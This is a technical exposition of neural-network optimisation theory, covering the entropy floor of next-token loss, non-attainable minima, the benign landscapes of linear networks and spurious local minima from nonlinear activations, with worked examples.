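Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, called the context. The same context can occur many times in the training text with different next tokens, so the training data contain repeated inputs with conflicting labels. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) derives the resulting positive lower bound on the training loss.

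Let π(c) be the share of training examples with context c, let p(z|c) be the fraction of those in which token z comes next, and let q(z|c) be the model's probability for z. Grouping the examples by context turns the cross-entropy into

−Σ_c π(c) Σ_z p(z|c) ln q(z|c) = H + Σ_c π(c) Σ_z p(z|c) ln[p(z|c)/q(z|c)],

where H = −Σ_c π(c) Σ_z p(z|c) ln p(z|c) is the empirical entropy of the next token given its context. The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative: since ln t ≤ t − 1, its negative is at most Σ_z [q(z|c) − p(z|c)] over the tokens that follow c, and this is at most zero. The training loss therefore cannot fall below H, however large the model is.

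One of Thrampoulidis's examples is the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer". Suppose the training text contains it four times, followed twice by "doctor" and once each by "lawyer" and "reviewer". The probabilities that minimise the loss are ½, ¼ and ¼, which give an average loss of 1.04 on these four examples. A context that occurs only once, or always has the same continuation, adds nothing to H.

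The loss cannot reach the floor with finite weights if some token never follows some context, as is normal in language. The model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score (the logit) and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every token has a positive probability. For example, suppose that 50,000 tokens never follow the context above and each has a logit of −γ, while the three observed tokens have logits equal to the logarithms of their frequencies. The loss then exceeds the floor by ln(1 + 50,000 e^(−γ)), which is 1.18 at γ = 10 and 0.0001 at γ = 20, and approaches zero only as γ goes to infinity.

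Whether the model can approach H depends on its capacity. Thrampoulidis studies a linear layer on top of fixed context vectors and finds two conditions. The layer must be able to give the observed tokens the right relative odds, and to lower the probabilities of all unobserved tokens without changing those odds. Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent, since the layer can then produce any logits. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives conditions for the case where training also chooses the context vectors freely, and again finite logits do not reach H.

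Madden and colleagues prove that, for models in general, the infimum equals H only if the number of parameters is at least roughly proportional to the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size. For a transformer (the standard architecture for language models), a single layer with that many parameters, up to a constant factor, is enough. In their experiment, training brought such a model's loss down to H.

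### When the network cannot attain the infimum

Under cross-entropy with hard labels, no minimiser exists because no output minimises the loss. Under squared error, each example has a best output, but the network may only be able to approach the best list of outputs. The risk is 1/n times the squared distance between the network's outputs and the labels, so minimising it means finding the point nearest the labels in the set of output lists the network can produce. Le and colleagues prove that a minimiser exists for every training set exactly when this set is closed for every choice of training inputs, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. If the set lacks such a limit, using that limit as the labels gives a risk that can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

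The six training examples of Lim and colleagues, with two outputs and two hidden ReLU neurons, work this way. For an input (x₁, x₂) and a number t > 0, let the hidden neurons be

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + (2t + 1)x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + (t − 1)x₂),

and let the two outputs be h₁ − 2h₂ and h₂/t.

| Input | Label | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
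| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1/t) |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 2/t) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The risk is 5/(6t²), which tends to zero as t grows, but two hidden neurons cannot fit the data exactly. For an exact fit, the output layer would have to be an invertible map of the plane, because the labels do not all lie on one line. The hidden outputs at the first five inputs would then lie on a line, with the last two gaps twice as long as the first two. Two ReLU neurons cannot produce those gaps from equally spaced inputs. A third neuron makes an exact fit possible. With h₁ = ReLU(−x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂), the outputs h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ and h₃ fit all six labels.

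With sigmoid neurons, a minimiser can fail to exist even with a single output and three examples. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, analyse the network c + v·sigmoid(wx + b), which has one hidden neuron and an added constant c. It can exactly fit any two examples with distinct inputs. It can also fit three examples with distinct inputs if their labels strictly rise or strictly fall as the input increases. Otherwise, there is no minimiser unless all three labels are equal.

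The three-point data set, with labels (1, 0, 1), is of this kind. The network's function always rises, always falls or is constant. The lowest risk a function of this shape can have is ⅙, when it fits one outer label and outputs ½ at the other two inputs. With v = −1, c = 3/2 and w = b = t, the outputs at −1, 0 and 1 tend to 1, ½ and ½ as t grows, and the risk falls from 0.1689 at t = 5 to 0.16668 at t = 10. No setting attains ⅙, because a sigmoid that is not constant never takes the same value twice, and the best constant has a risk of 2/9. The network has four parameters for three examples, so it is over-parameterised. With a second sigmoid neuron it can fit the labels exactly.

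Lim and colleagues show that for a single tanh neuron with inputs 0, 1 and 2, the training loss has no minimiser when the labels are 0, 2 and 1, or any labels sufficiently close to these. They could not settle whether ReLU networks can also lack a minimiser for a whole region of labels.

Cubic activations show the gap between approaching zero and reaching it especially clearly. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, take the activation σ(t) = tᵖ, a constant added to the output, and a target that is a sloping straight line. They measure the squared error over a whole interval instead of a finite set of inputs. The infimum is zero at every width, but the network attains it only with at least p neurons. For the cubic activation and the target x, one neuron comes close:

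(x + b)³/(3b²) − b/3 = x + x²/b + x³/(3b²).

As b grows, the last two terms vanish. Over the interval from −1 to 1, the integrated squared error is about 0.004 at b = 10 and 0.00004 at b = 100. Three neurons give the target exactly, since

x = [(x + 1)³ − 2x³ + (x − 1)³]/6.

Two neurons cannot cancel both the cubic and the quadratic terms while keeping the linear one. The same conclusion holds for squared error on a training set with four or more distinct inputs and labels yᵢ = xᵢ, because a cubic polynomial that agrees with x at four points equals x everywhere.

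In many such examples the network approximates a derivative. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, describe how two neurons with nearly equal biases and large, opposite output weights produce k[σ(t + 1/k) − σ(t)], which tends to σ′(t) as k grows. If the activation is smooth, the network usually cannot compute this derivative exactly with the same number of neurons. For ReLU, the derivative is a jump from 0 to 1. A steep ramp matches this jump on a finite training set if no input lies on the ramp, so finite weights are enough. This helps explain why shallow ReLU networks with one output always have a global minimum on finite data. Le and colleagues prove that this remains true even if any chosen set of weights is fixed at zero.

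Depth can remove this advantage when the error is measured over a whole region. Kassing constructs a continuous target on a square for which the error of a ReLU network with two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second has no global minimum. In a shallow network, a pair of neurons makes a ramp that is symmetric about the jump it approximates, and a convexity argument shows that some ramp with finite slope has lower error than the jump. The edge of a second-layer neuron's active region can bend, which breaks the symmetry, and Kassing chooses the target so that the jump has lower error than any ramp.

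### What happens to the weights

If no setting attains the infimum of the risk, the weights must grow without bound along any sequence of settings whose risk tends to that infimum. Gallon and colleagues' argument needs only that the risk is a continuous function of the parameters, so it covers cross-entropy as well as squared error. If infinitely many of the settings stayed within some bounded region, a subsequence of them would converge to a single setting. By continuity, the risk there would equal the infimum, contrary to the assumption. The argument does not show that gradient descent ever produces a sequence whose risk tends to the infimum.

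Not every weight has to grow. In the sigmoid example, the hidden weight and bias diverge while the output weight stays at −1. In the cubic example, the output weight shrinks to zero.

Restricting the weights to a closed, bounded region guarantees that a continuous loss has a minimiser, but the minimum can be above zero. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) confines every parameter to the interval from −1 to 1. The logistic loss then has a minimum, which is above zero. For example, a single ReLU neuron with one input between 0 and 1 and an added output constant can output at most 3 under this restriction, so its loss on any example is at least ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.049.

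Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the risk, where λ is a positive number and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty grows without bound as the parameters grow, so a minimiser exists. The sum of risk and penalty is zero only if all the parameters are zero and that network fits the data. In a ReLU network without biases on the three-point data set, a neuron with weights v and w contributes at most |vw| at one of the outer inputs and nothing at the other, and its penalty is λ(v² + w²) ≥ 2λ|vw|. With two or more neurons and λ below ⅓, the best outputs at the outer inputs are therefore 1 − 3λ instead of 1, and the empirical risk at the penalised minimum is 6λ². For λ = 0.01, the outputs are 0.97 and the risk is 0.0006. From λ = ⅓ upwards, all the weights are zero at the penalised minimum and the risk is ⅔.

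As λ shrinks to zero, the solution in this example approaches the interpolating network with the smallest sum of squared weights. Martinet and Bungert prove a similar result for shallow ReLU networks and a class of losses defined over a whole region. If the original loss has a minimiser, then as the penalty vanishes, sequences of minimisers of the penalised loss have limits that minimise the original loss with the smallest possible parameter norm. Le and colleagues trained a ReLU network with a fixed pattern of zero weights to fit a target that it can approach but not compute. Weight decay kept the weights bounded, but the run without it reached a lower training loss.

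For squared error, a network that can produce every list of outputs needs no such limit. Its reachable set is the whole n-dimensional space, which contains the labels, so some finite setting of the weights has a risk of exactly zero. A network with at least n neurons and a non-polynomial activation can produce every list of outputs on n distinct inputs. With several outputs, we can solve for each output's weights separately, using the same feature matrix of rank n. Under cross-entropy with hard labels, the same network still has no global minimum, because every finite output has a positive loss.

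## Why is every local minimum global in a linear network?

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so its output depends only on the product of the matrices. Under a convex loss, the risk is a convex function of that product, so every local minimum with respect to the product is global. Splitting the product into factors makes the risk non-convex in the weights, but with squared error it adds only saddle points, at any depth and width.

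### A convex problem split into factors

A linear network with L weight matrices computes

W_L ··· W₂W₁x,

where L = 2 gives a shallow network. Each input has a constant coordinate 1 appended where biases are wanted. Let A stand for the product of the matrices and g(A) for the risk of the linear map A. With squared error, g(A) is the average of ‖yᵢ − Axᵢ‖², which is ordinary least squares. The risk of the network is R(W₁, …, W_L) = g(W_L ··· W₁).

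In the smallest case, the risk is (1 − vw)², which is a parabola g(a) = (1 − a)² in the product a = vw. The risk is not convex in (v, w), because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, a saddle point halfway between them. The matrix of second derivatives at the saddle has eigenvalues −2 in the direction v = w and 2 in the direction v = −w.

The parabola g has slope −2 at a = 0, so a = 0 is not a critical point of the convex problem. The gradient with respect to the weights vanishes at the origin only because changing one weight while the other is zero leaves the product at zero. To show that the origin is not a local minimum, we can move to v = 0 and w = δ, with δ ≠ 0, where the product is still 0 and the risk is still 1. If the origin were a local minimum, this point would be one too for small enough δ, so its gradient would have to be zero. But the derivative with respect to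 v, −2w(1 − vw), equals −2δ there. The general proof uses the same step.

The curve of global minima, vw = 1, has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) show in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* how many such pieces there are for linear networks in general. If a product has the highest rank the network allows, the weights that produce it form 2ᵇ connected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers whose width equals that rank. Here b = 1, and adding a second hidden neuron makes b = 0 and joins the two branches.

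### From shallow networks to any depth

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, were the first to prove that every local minimum is global in a shallow linear network with squared error. They had in mind autoencoders, which have as many outputs as inputs and a narrower hidden layer. The global minimum is the best linear fit restricted to its strongest principal directions, one per hidden neuron. They conjectured that every local minimum is global in deeper linear networks too.

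Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any number of layers. He also showed that every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle point. (The paper's title promises more than linear networks. It extends the theorem to ReLU only by assuming that neurons switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights.)

Depth changes the saddle points. With one hidden layer, the risk curves downwards in some direction at every saddle. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no such direction. For example, a network with two hidden layers of one unit each can have the risk (1 − uvw)², whose second derivatives are all zero at the saddle at the origin. Setting all three weights to 0.1 lowers this risk only from 1 to 0.998, whereas setting both weights to 0.1 in the two-weight risk (1 − uv)² lowers it to 0.980.

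*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) replaces squared error with any convex differentiable loss but requires a condition on the widths. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Li Zhang, 2020) builds on its argument to remove the remaining assumptions for squared error. In the table, the columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the labels, and Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ.

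| Theorem | Loss | Hidden layers | Widths | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | squared | one | as many outputs as inputs, fewer hidden neurons | XXᵀ and XYᵀ invertible, eigenvalues of Σ distinct |
| Kawaguchi | squared | any number | any, with no more outputs than inputs | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, eigenvalues of Σ distinct |
| Li Zhang | squared | any number | any | any |
| Laurent and von Brecht | any convex and differentiable | any number | every hidden layer at least as wide as the input layer, or every one at least as wide as the output layer | any |

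Li Zhang's proof cuts the network at its narrowest layer and multiplies together the weight matrices on each side, which leaves a shallow network whose two matrices are these products. At a spurious local minimum, both products must have full rank. Small changes to the outermost weight matrices can then produce any small change to the two products, so the shallow network would also have a spurious local minimum, which is impossible with squared error.

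The November 2026 paper *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* assumes only that the data matrix has full column rank. It states that a continuous path leads from every saddle point to a global minimum, and that the risk decreases along this path.

### Carrying a local minimum over to the convex problem

Laurent and von Brecht's proof is short, and the shallow case contains its main idea. Let W be the hidden weights, with one row for each of the m neurons, and V the output weights, with one row for each output. Let G be the gradient of g at the product A = VW. The proof shows that G = 0 at every local minimum of the network's risk. Since g is convex, A is a global minimum of g, so no weights give a lower risk.

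At a local minimum the derivatives with respect to both matrices vanish, which gives

GWᵀ = 0 and VᵀG = 0.

Suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input layer, so m ≥ d. If W has rank d, then Wᵀ has a right inverse, and the first equation gives G = 0.

If W has a lower rank, its m rows are linearly dependent, so some nonzero vector u satisfies uᵀW = 0. In other words, a certain combination of the hidden neurons is zero on every input. The output layer can therefore use this combination freely. Replacing V by V + zuᵀ, for any vector z, leaves the product unchanged, because

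(V + zuᵀ)W = VW + z(uᵀW) = VW.

For small z, the new setting is close to the old one and has the same risk, so it is also a local minimum and its derivatives are zero. Hence (V + zuᵀ)ᵀG = 0. Subtracting VᵀG = 0 leaves u(zᵀG) = 0, and since u is not zero, zᵀG = 0. This holds for every small z, so G = 0.

If the hidden layer is instead at least as wide as the output layer, the same argument works on the transposed matrices. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht repeat the sidestep one layer at a time.

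The argument doesn't depend on the data and uses convexity only in its last step. With a single output, every hidden layer is at least as wide as the output layer, so the theorem covers single-output linear networks of any depth and width. It also covers cases where no global minimum exists. For example, under the logistic loss with linearly separable data, g has no critical point, so the network has no local minimum.

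### Losses with kinks

The proof needs one well-defined gradient G, which a loss with a kink may not have. Laurent and von Brecht show that the result can then fail, using the convex function |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1, where (x, y) is the product of a scalar and a vector. The function's lowest value is −1, but the factorised problem has a local minimum with value 0.

Ordinary training with absolute error can fail in the same way. Take one hidden neuron, no biases, and two examples: (1, 0) with label 0 and (0, 1) with label 1. The mean absolute error is

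½(|vw₁| + |1 − vw₂|).

At v = 0 and w = (1, 0), the loss is ½. Reducing the error on the second example requires moving v away from zero, which also produces an error on the first. Near this setting |w₁| is larger than |w₂|, so the new error outweighs the gain. The setting is therefore a spurious local minimum, although v = 1 and w = (0, 1) fit both examples exactly.

With squared error, the same setting is not a minimum. The error on the first example grows with v², while the error on the second falls in proportion to v. At v = 0.05 and w = (1, 0.1), the mean squared error is 0.496, which is below ½.

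The loss also has to be convex. If g(a) = a₁² − a₂², the risk with one hidden neuron is v²(w₁² − w₂²). It has a local minimum at v = 0 and w = (1, 0) that is not global, because g has no lower bound.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output layer. A network whose narrowest layer has r neurons can only represent matrices of rank r or less. These matrices do not form a convex set when there is a bottleneck: diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) have rank one, but their average has rank two. Trager and colleagues call an architecture "filling" if it can express every linear map and "non-filling" if a bottleneck prevents this. They conclude that linear networks lack bad minima for two unrelated reasons. In filling architectures, any smooth convex loss is enough, because minimising it over the product of the weight matrices is a convex problem. In non-filling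 architectures, the result depends on a special property of squared error.

Training a non-filling network with squared error amounts to finding the matrix of rank r closest to a fixed target matrix, after a rescaling that accounts for the inputs. The singular values of the target measure its strength along its principal directions. If they are distinct and positive, each critical point of rank r keeps r of these directions and drops the rest. A critical point that keeps a weaker direction and drops a stronger one cannot be a local minimum, because even a slight rotation of the weaker direction towards the stronger one reduces the distance.

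For example, let the target be diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, and let r = 1. Keeping only the first, second or third direction gives a squared distance of 5, 10 or 13. Rotating from the second direction towards the first by an angle θ gives 14 − (2 + sin²θ)², which falls steadily from 10 to 5. The saddle at 10 has one independent direction of descent and the saddle at 13 has two. This fits Baldi's warning in another early paper that the lower the risk at a saddle of a linear network, the fewer the directions of descent.

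Reweighting the squared errors can create local minima that are not global. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs can be trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels (1, 0) and (0, 2). It can fit either example exactly while outputting zero on the other. Fitting only the second example gives the global minimum, a mean squared error of ½, while fitting only the first gives an error of 2.

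Under ordinary squared error, the second of these settings is a saddle. If the hidden neuron and the output weights both tilt by a small amount t, the two outputs that should be zero become t, the output that should be 2 rises from 0 to t², and the error falls from 2 to 2 − t² + t⁴/2. Suppose instead that errors in the outputs that should be zero count three times. The global minimum still has an error of ½, but the same tilt now raises the error from 2 to 2 + t² + t⁴/2. No other small change lowers the error either. If the two outputs that should be zero become q and s, the output that should be 2 rises only to about qs. The summed error then increases by 3(q² + s²) and decreases by about 4qs, which is at most 2(q² + s²). The network therefore has a spurious local minimum even though the loss is smooth and convex.

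Trager and colleagues found this behaviour to be typical. For three-by-three matrices of rank one, ordinary squared distance has three critical points. After almost any linear change of coordinates, it has 39, counting complex solutions, and in random trials they found losses with several local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses the same limit to argue that tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks, need squared error too.

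### Shared weights

All the theorems above assume that the entries of each weight matrix can vary independently. Convolutional layers break this assumption because they reuse the same short list of weights, the filter, at each position along the input. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2022) shows that linear convolutional networks can have spurious local minima even with squared error, which settles a question open since 1989.

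Their simplest architecture has two filters of length two, (p, q) and (r, s), and computes αx₁ + βx₂ + γx₃ with

α = pr, β = ps + qr, γ = qs.

These are the coefficients of the polynomial (pt + q)(rt + s), which has real roots, so β² ≥ 4αγ. For the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with labels 1, 0 and 1.5, an exact fit would need β = 0 and αγ = 1.5, which would violate the inequality. The network's lowest possible mean squared error is ⅓, which it reaches by fitting the last two labels.

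The coefficients (1, 0, 0) fit the first two labels and give a local minimum with an error of ¾. Raising γ above zero requires moving β away from zero, which adds β² to the summed error, while the largest possible γ, about β²/4, removes only about ¾β². This local minimum exists even though the network has four parameters for three examples. A fully connected linear network would fit the same data exactly.

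### Weight decay

Weight decay introduces spurious local minima in deep linear networks, but not in shallow ones. Laurent and von Brecht's proof includes a step that changes the individual matrices while keeping their product fixed. With weight decay, this step can change the objective, because the penalty depends on the individual matrices.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, analyse the case with one weight per layer,

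(a − w_L ··· w₁)² + (λ/L)(w₁² + … + w_L²).

Suppose the target a is 1 and λ = 0.3. With two weights, the origin is still a saddle: setting both to t changes the objective from 1 to 1 − 1.7t² + t⁴. With three weights, the product is only t³, so for small t the penalty λt² outweighs any gain in fit. The origin is then a local minimum with an objective of 1. The global minimum has weights of about 0.964, a product of 0.896 and an objective of 0.29.

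The origin is a local minimum of the three-weight problem for every positive λ, and it is the global minimum when λ exceeds about 1.19. Kamber and Parhi prove a similar result for matrices, assuming the architecture is filling. For almost every target, all global minimisers have the same product, and this product is zero once λ exceeds a threshold.

*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies all the critical points of the penalised loss for matrix factorisation with orthogonal inputs. With two factors, every critical point is a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. With three or more, a local minimum fits some number of the target's strongest singular directions and sets the others to zero, and it is spurious if that number is wrong for the given penalty. Except at finitely many strengths,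 the penalty removes the saddles without negative curvature that unpenalised deep networks have.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) traces what happens as the penalty weakens. In one example, the relation between inputs and outputs has three singular directions, with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. A shallow network learns nothing while the penalty coefficient is above 0.95. It then learns one more direction each time the coefficient falls below one of these strengths, and each direction grows smoothly from zero. In deeper networks, minima with different numbers of learned directions coexist, and the best solution jumps from one to another.

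### The risk at the minimum

Without a penalty, training a filling linear network to a local minimum gives the same risk as solving the least-squares problem directly. Ladewig and colleagues give a formula for the risk at every critical point under squared error:

R = (mean squared length of the labels) − Σ λᵢ, summed over the directions that the network has learned.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ/n, which measure how much of the labels the best linear fit explains along each of its principal directions. At a global minimum the network has learned all these directions, or the r strongest if it has a bottleneck of width r. The formula doesn't depend on the network's depth or on the width of any layer other than the bottleneck.

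The minimum training loss is zero only if some linear map fits all the labels. With d input coordinates, one output and a bias, a linear network has d + 1 effective coefficients, so its possible outputs on n training inputs form a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. If n is no larger than d + 1 and the inputs, with the constant appended, are linearly independent, the network can fit any labels. With more than d + 1 examples, it cannot fit most choices of labels. If the labels are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected minimum is 1 − (d + 1)/n when the d + 1 coordinates, including the constant, are linearly independent over the training set. For 1,000 examples with 20 input coordinates, the expected minimum is 0.979, even with a million hidden neurons. The ReLU construction of Bubeck and colleagues fits the same number of examples exactly with 200 neurons if the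 inputs are in general position.

On the three-point data set, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 1, 0 and 1, the best line has slope zero by symmetry, and its height is the average label, ⅔. The errors are ⅓, −⅔ and ⅓, so the risk is

⅓(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 2/9.

The formula also gives 2/9, since the mean squared label is ⅔ and the constant fit reduces this by 4/9. With only one output, there is only one direction to learn, so every critical point has a risk of either 2/9 or, if the product of the matrices is zero, ⅔. Every local minimum has a risk of 2/9, whatever the width or depth. At these minima, the linear network's optimisation error is zero and its expressive error is 2/9. With two ReLU neurons, the expressive error falls to zero, but local minima are no longer guaranteed to be global.

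## Why do nonlinear activations create local minima above the global one?

A ReLU neuron is active on an example when its weighted sum wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive, and it then outputs that sum. If every hidden neuron is active on every training example, the network computes an affine function of the training inputs, and it still does so after any small change to the weights. Weights that give the best affine fit to the data while keeping every neuron active are therefore a local minimum of the risk. This minimum is above the global one if the network can fit the data better with some neurons inactive on some examples, which is nearly always the case.

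Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, gave several data sets on which training can end at a strongly sub-optimal local minimum. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that spurious local minima, meaning those above the global minimum, are typical for ReLU-like activations. Their theorem covers a shallow network with one output, at least two hidden neurons and a constant added to the output, trained with squared error on distinct inputs. The activation has a slope s₊ > 0 for positive arguments and a different slope s₋ ≥ 0 for negative ones, as in ReLU (slopes 1 and 0) and leaky ReLU (for example, 1 and 0.01). If no affine function fits the labels exactly, the network has infinitely many spurious local minima whose risk equals that of the best affine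 fit.

### The best affine fit as a local minimum

Let ȳ(x) = a·x + c be the least-squares fit, and choose k > 0 large enough that ȳ(xᵢ) + k is positive on every training example. In a ReLU network, one neuron has hidden weights a, bias c + k and output weight 1, and the output constant is −k. The other neurons have zero hidden weights, bias k and zero output weight, so they are active everywhere but contribute nothing. The network then outputs ȳ(xᵢ) on each example.

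Since there are finitely many examples, all the weighted sums stay positive after a small enough change to the parameters. The network still computes an affine function, which we can write as ȳ(x) + e(x), and its risk is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ(xᵢ))² + (1/n) Σᵢ e(xᵢ)².

The cross term is zero because the errors of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to every affine function of the inputs. The second sum cannot be negative, so no nearby choice of parameters has a lower risk. Rescaling a neuron's weights gives more minima of the same kind, and the construction works at any width of two or more neurons.

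On the three-point data set, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 1, 0 and 1, the best affine fit is the constant ⅔. Taking k = 1 gives the two neurons biases of 5/3 and 1. The second neuron can also replace the output constant if its output weight is −1. The same six-parameter network fits the data exactly with other weights.

| | Hidden weight | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum, neuron 1 | 0 | 5/3 | 1 |
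| Local minimum, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Global minimum, neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Global minimum, neuron 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At the local minimum the network outputs 5/3 − 1 = ⅔ everywhere. As long as each hidden weight and bias changes by less than ½, both neurons remain active at all three inputs, and the network computes px + q with p = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ and q = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂. Its risk is then

R = 2/9 + ⅔p² + (q − ⅔)²,

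which is never below 2/9. At the global minimum the risk is 0. The gap of 2/9 is the mean square of the part of the labels that no affine function explains, and all of it is optimisation error.

Whenever the network can interpolate, the gap equals the least-squares risk, so it is small if the labels are nearly affine in the inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 random labels, the expected least-squares risk is 0.979, so even a ReLU network that can fit the labels exactly has local minima hardly better than outputting zero everywhere.

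### Finding a better point

To show that the local minimum is spurious, Yun and colleagues construct a setting with lower risk. They sort the examples by fitted value and cut the list at a place where the errors ȳ(xᵢ) − yᵢ below the cut do not add up to zero. All the errors together do, so the errors above the cut have the opposite total. It would help to shift the outputs below the cut one way and those above it the other way, which two ReLU neurons can do:

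f(x) = β + ReLU(ȳ(x) − β + γ) − ReLU(−ȳ(x) + β + γ).

Here β lies midway between the fitted values on either side of the cut, and γ is a small number of either sign. Only the first neuron is active above the cut, where the output is ȳ(x) + γ, and only the second is active below it, where the output is ȳ(x) − γ. If S is the sum of the errors below the cut, the risk changes by −4γS/n + γ², which is negative when γ has the same sign as S and is small enough.

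For example, suppose the label at input 1 is 2 instead of 1. The best line is 1 + x/2, with a risk of ½. Cutting after the first example gives S = −½, and setting γ = −⅛ changes the outputs from ½, 1 and 3/2 to ⅝, ⅞ and 11/8. The risk falls to 0.432.

With the original labels, all three fitted values are ⅔, so no cut can separate them. Yun and colleagues deal with such ties by first tilting the fit slightly. The tilt raises the risk in proportion to its square, but the cut it allows lowers the risk in proportion to the tilt itself, so a small enough tilt lowers the risk overall. With a slope of −0.1, their construction lowers the risk from 0.222 to 0.215. This proves that the local minimum is spurious, but it does not locate the global minimum.

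The gap does not shrink as the activation gets closer to linear. If σ has slopes 1.001 and 1, then σ(x) + σ(−x) = 0.001|x|, and two neurons with output weights of 1,000 still fit the three-point data set exactly. The local minimum with risk 2/9 also remains. It stops being spurious only when the slopes are equal, because the lowest possible risk is then 2/9 instead of 0.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other curved activations

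The proof so far relies on the activation's linear pieces, which the sigmoid doesn't have. A second theorem of Yun and colleagues shows that spurious minima can exist without them. It uses two hidden neurons and three examples, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and labels 0, 0 and 1. The last input is halfway between the other two, so this is the earlier three-point data set with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The best affine fit is the constant ⅓, and its mean squared error is again 2/9.

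An exact fit with sigmoid neurons uses the hidden weights (0, −ln 3) and (−ln 3, −ln 7) and no biases.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0.3660 | 0.1791 | 0.0078 |

Output weights of about 129 and −257 scale the last column up to the labels.

At the spurious minimum, both neurons have hidden weights (−ln 3, −ln 3), no bias and an output weight of ⅔. The coordinates of each input add up to 1, so each neuron outputs ¼ on every input and the network outputs ⅓. The sigmoid is convex for negative arguments. After any small change to the parameters, its arguments are still negative and both output weights are still positive, so the network's output is convex along the line through the three inputs. Its value at the middle input is therefore at most the average of its values at the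 two outer inputs. The outputs (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) are closer to the labels than any others that satisfy this inequality, so no small change lowers the risk.

The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies to the original three-point data set. A network of two sigmoid neurons with hidden weights of 0, biases of ln 2 and output weights of ½ produces ⅔ for every input, and the sigmoid is concave at ln 2. This is a local minimum with a risk of 2/9, although two sigmoid neurons and an output constant can fit the labels exactly.

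Yun and colleagues prove their theorem with a Taylor expansion, which also allows some unfavourable curvature. In their tanh example, they set both neurons' outputs to ½ and the output weights to 1 and −⅓. They check the conditions for sigmoid, tanh, arctan, the quadratic, and ELU and SELU (both linear for positive arguments and exponential for negative ones), and treat ReLU-like activations separately. Unlike their first theorem, this one covers a single data set.

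### Deeper networks and other losses

*Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) extends the first theorem to any depth, several outputs and any piecewise linear activation with at least one kink where the slopes on the two sides do not add up to zero. This slope condition rules out multiples of |t|, but slightly wider layers make it unnecessary. The extension assumes that every hidden layer is wider than the output layer, the inputs are distinct, and no linear model can fit the data. It also assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable, with a derivative that is zero only where the output equals the label.

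The construction again starts from a linear model and keeps the inputs to each activation on one straight piece for all examples. If that piece is a short interval, a layer shrinks and shifts its weighted sums so that they all fit inside it, and the next layer reverses the shrinking and shifting. With weights near these values, the deep network behaves like a deep linear network.

For cross-entropy, the theorem implicitly assumes that a best linear model exists, because the construction starts from it. No such model exists if the classes are linearly separable and the labels are hard. He and colleagues mention linear inseparability in their introduction but do not list it among their formal assumptions.

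Minima of this kind also appear in experiments. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) proves that fully connected networks of any depth have local minima at which they perform no better on the training data than a linear model, and reports that such minima were easy to find in a range of classifiers. The theory guided the search, so the results do not show how often ordinary training ends at such minima.

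### Cells

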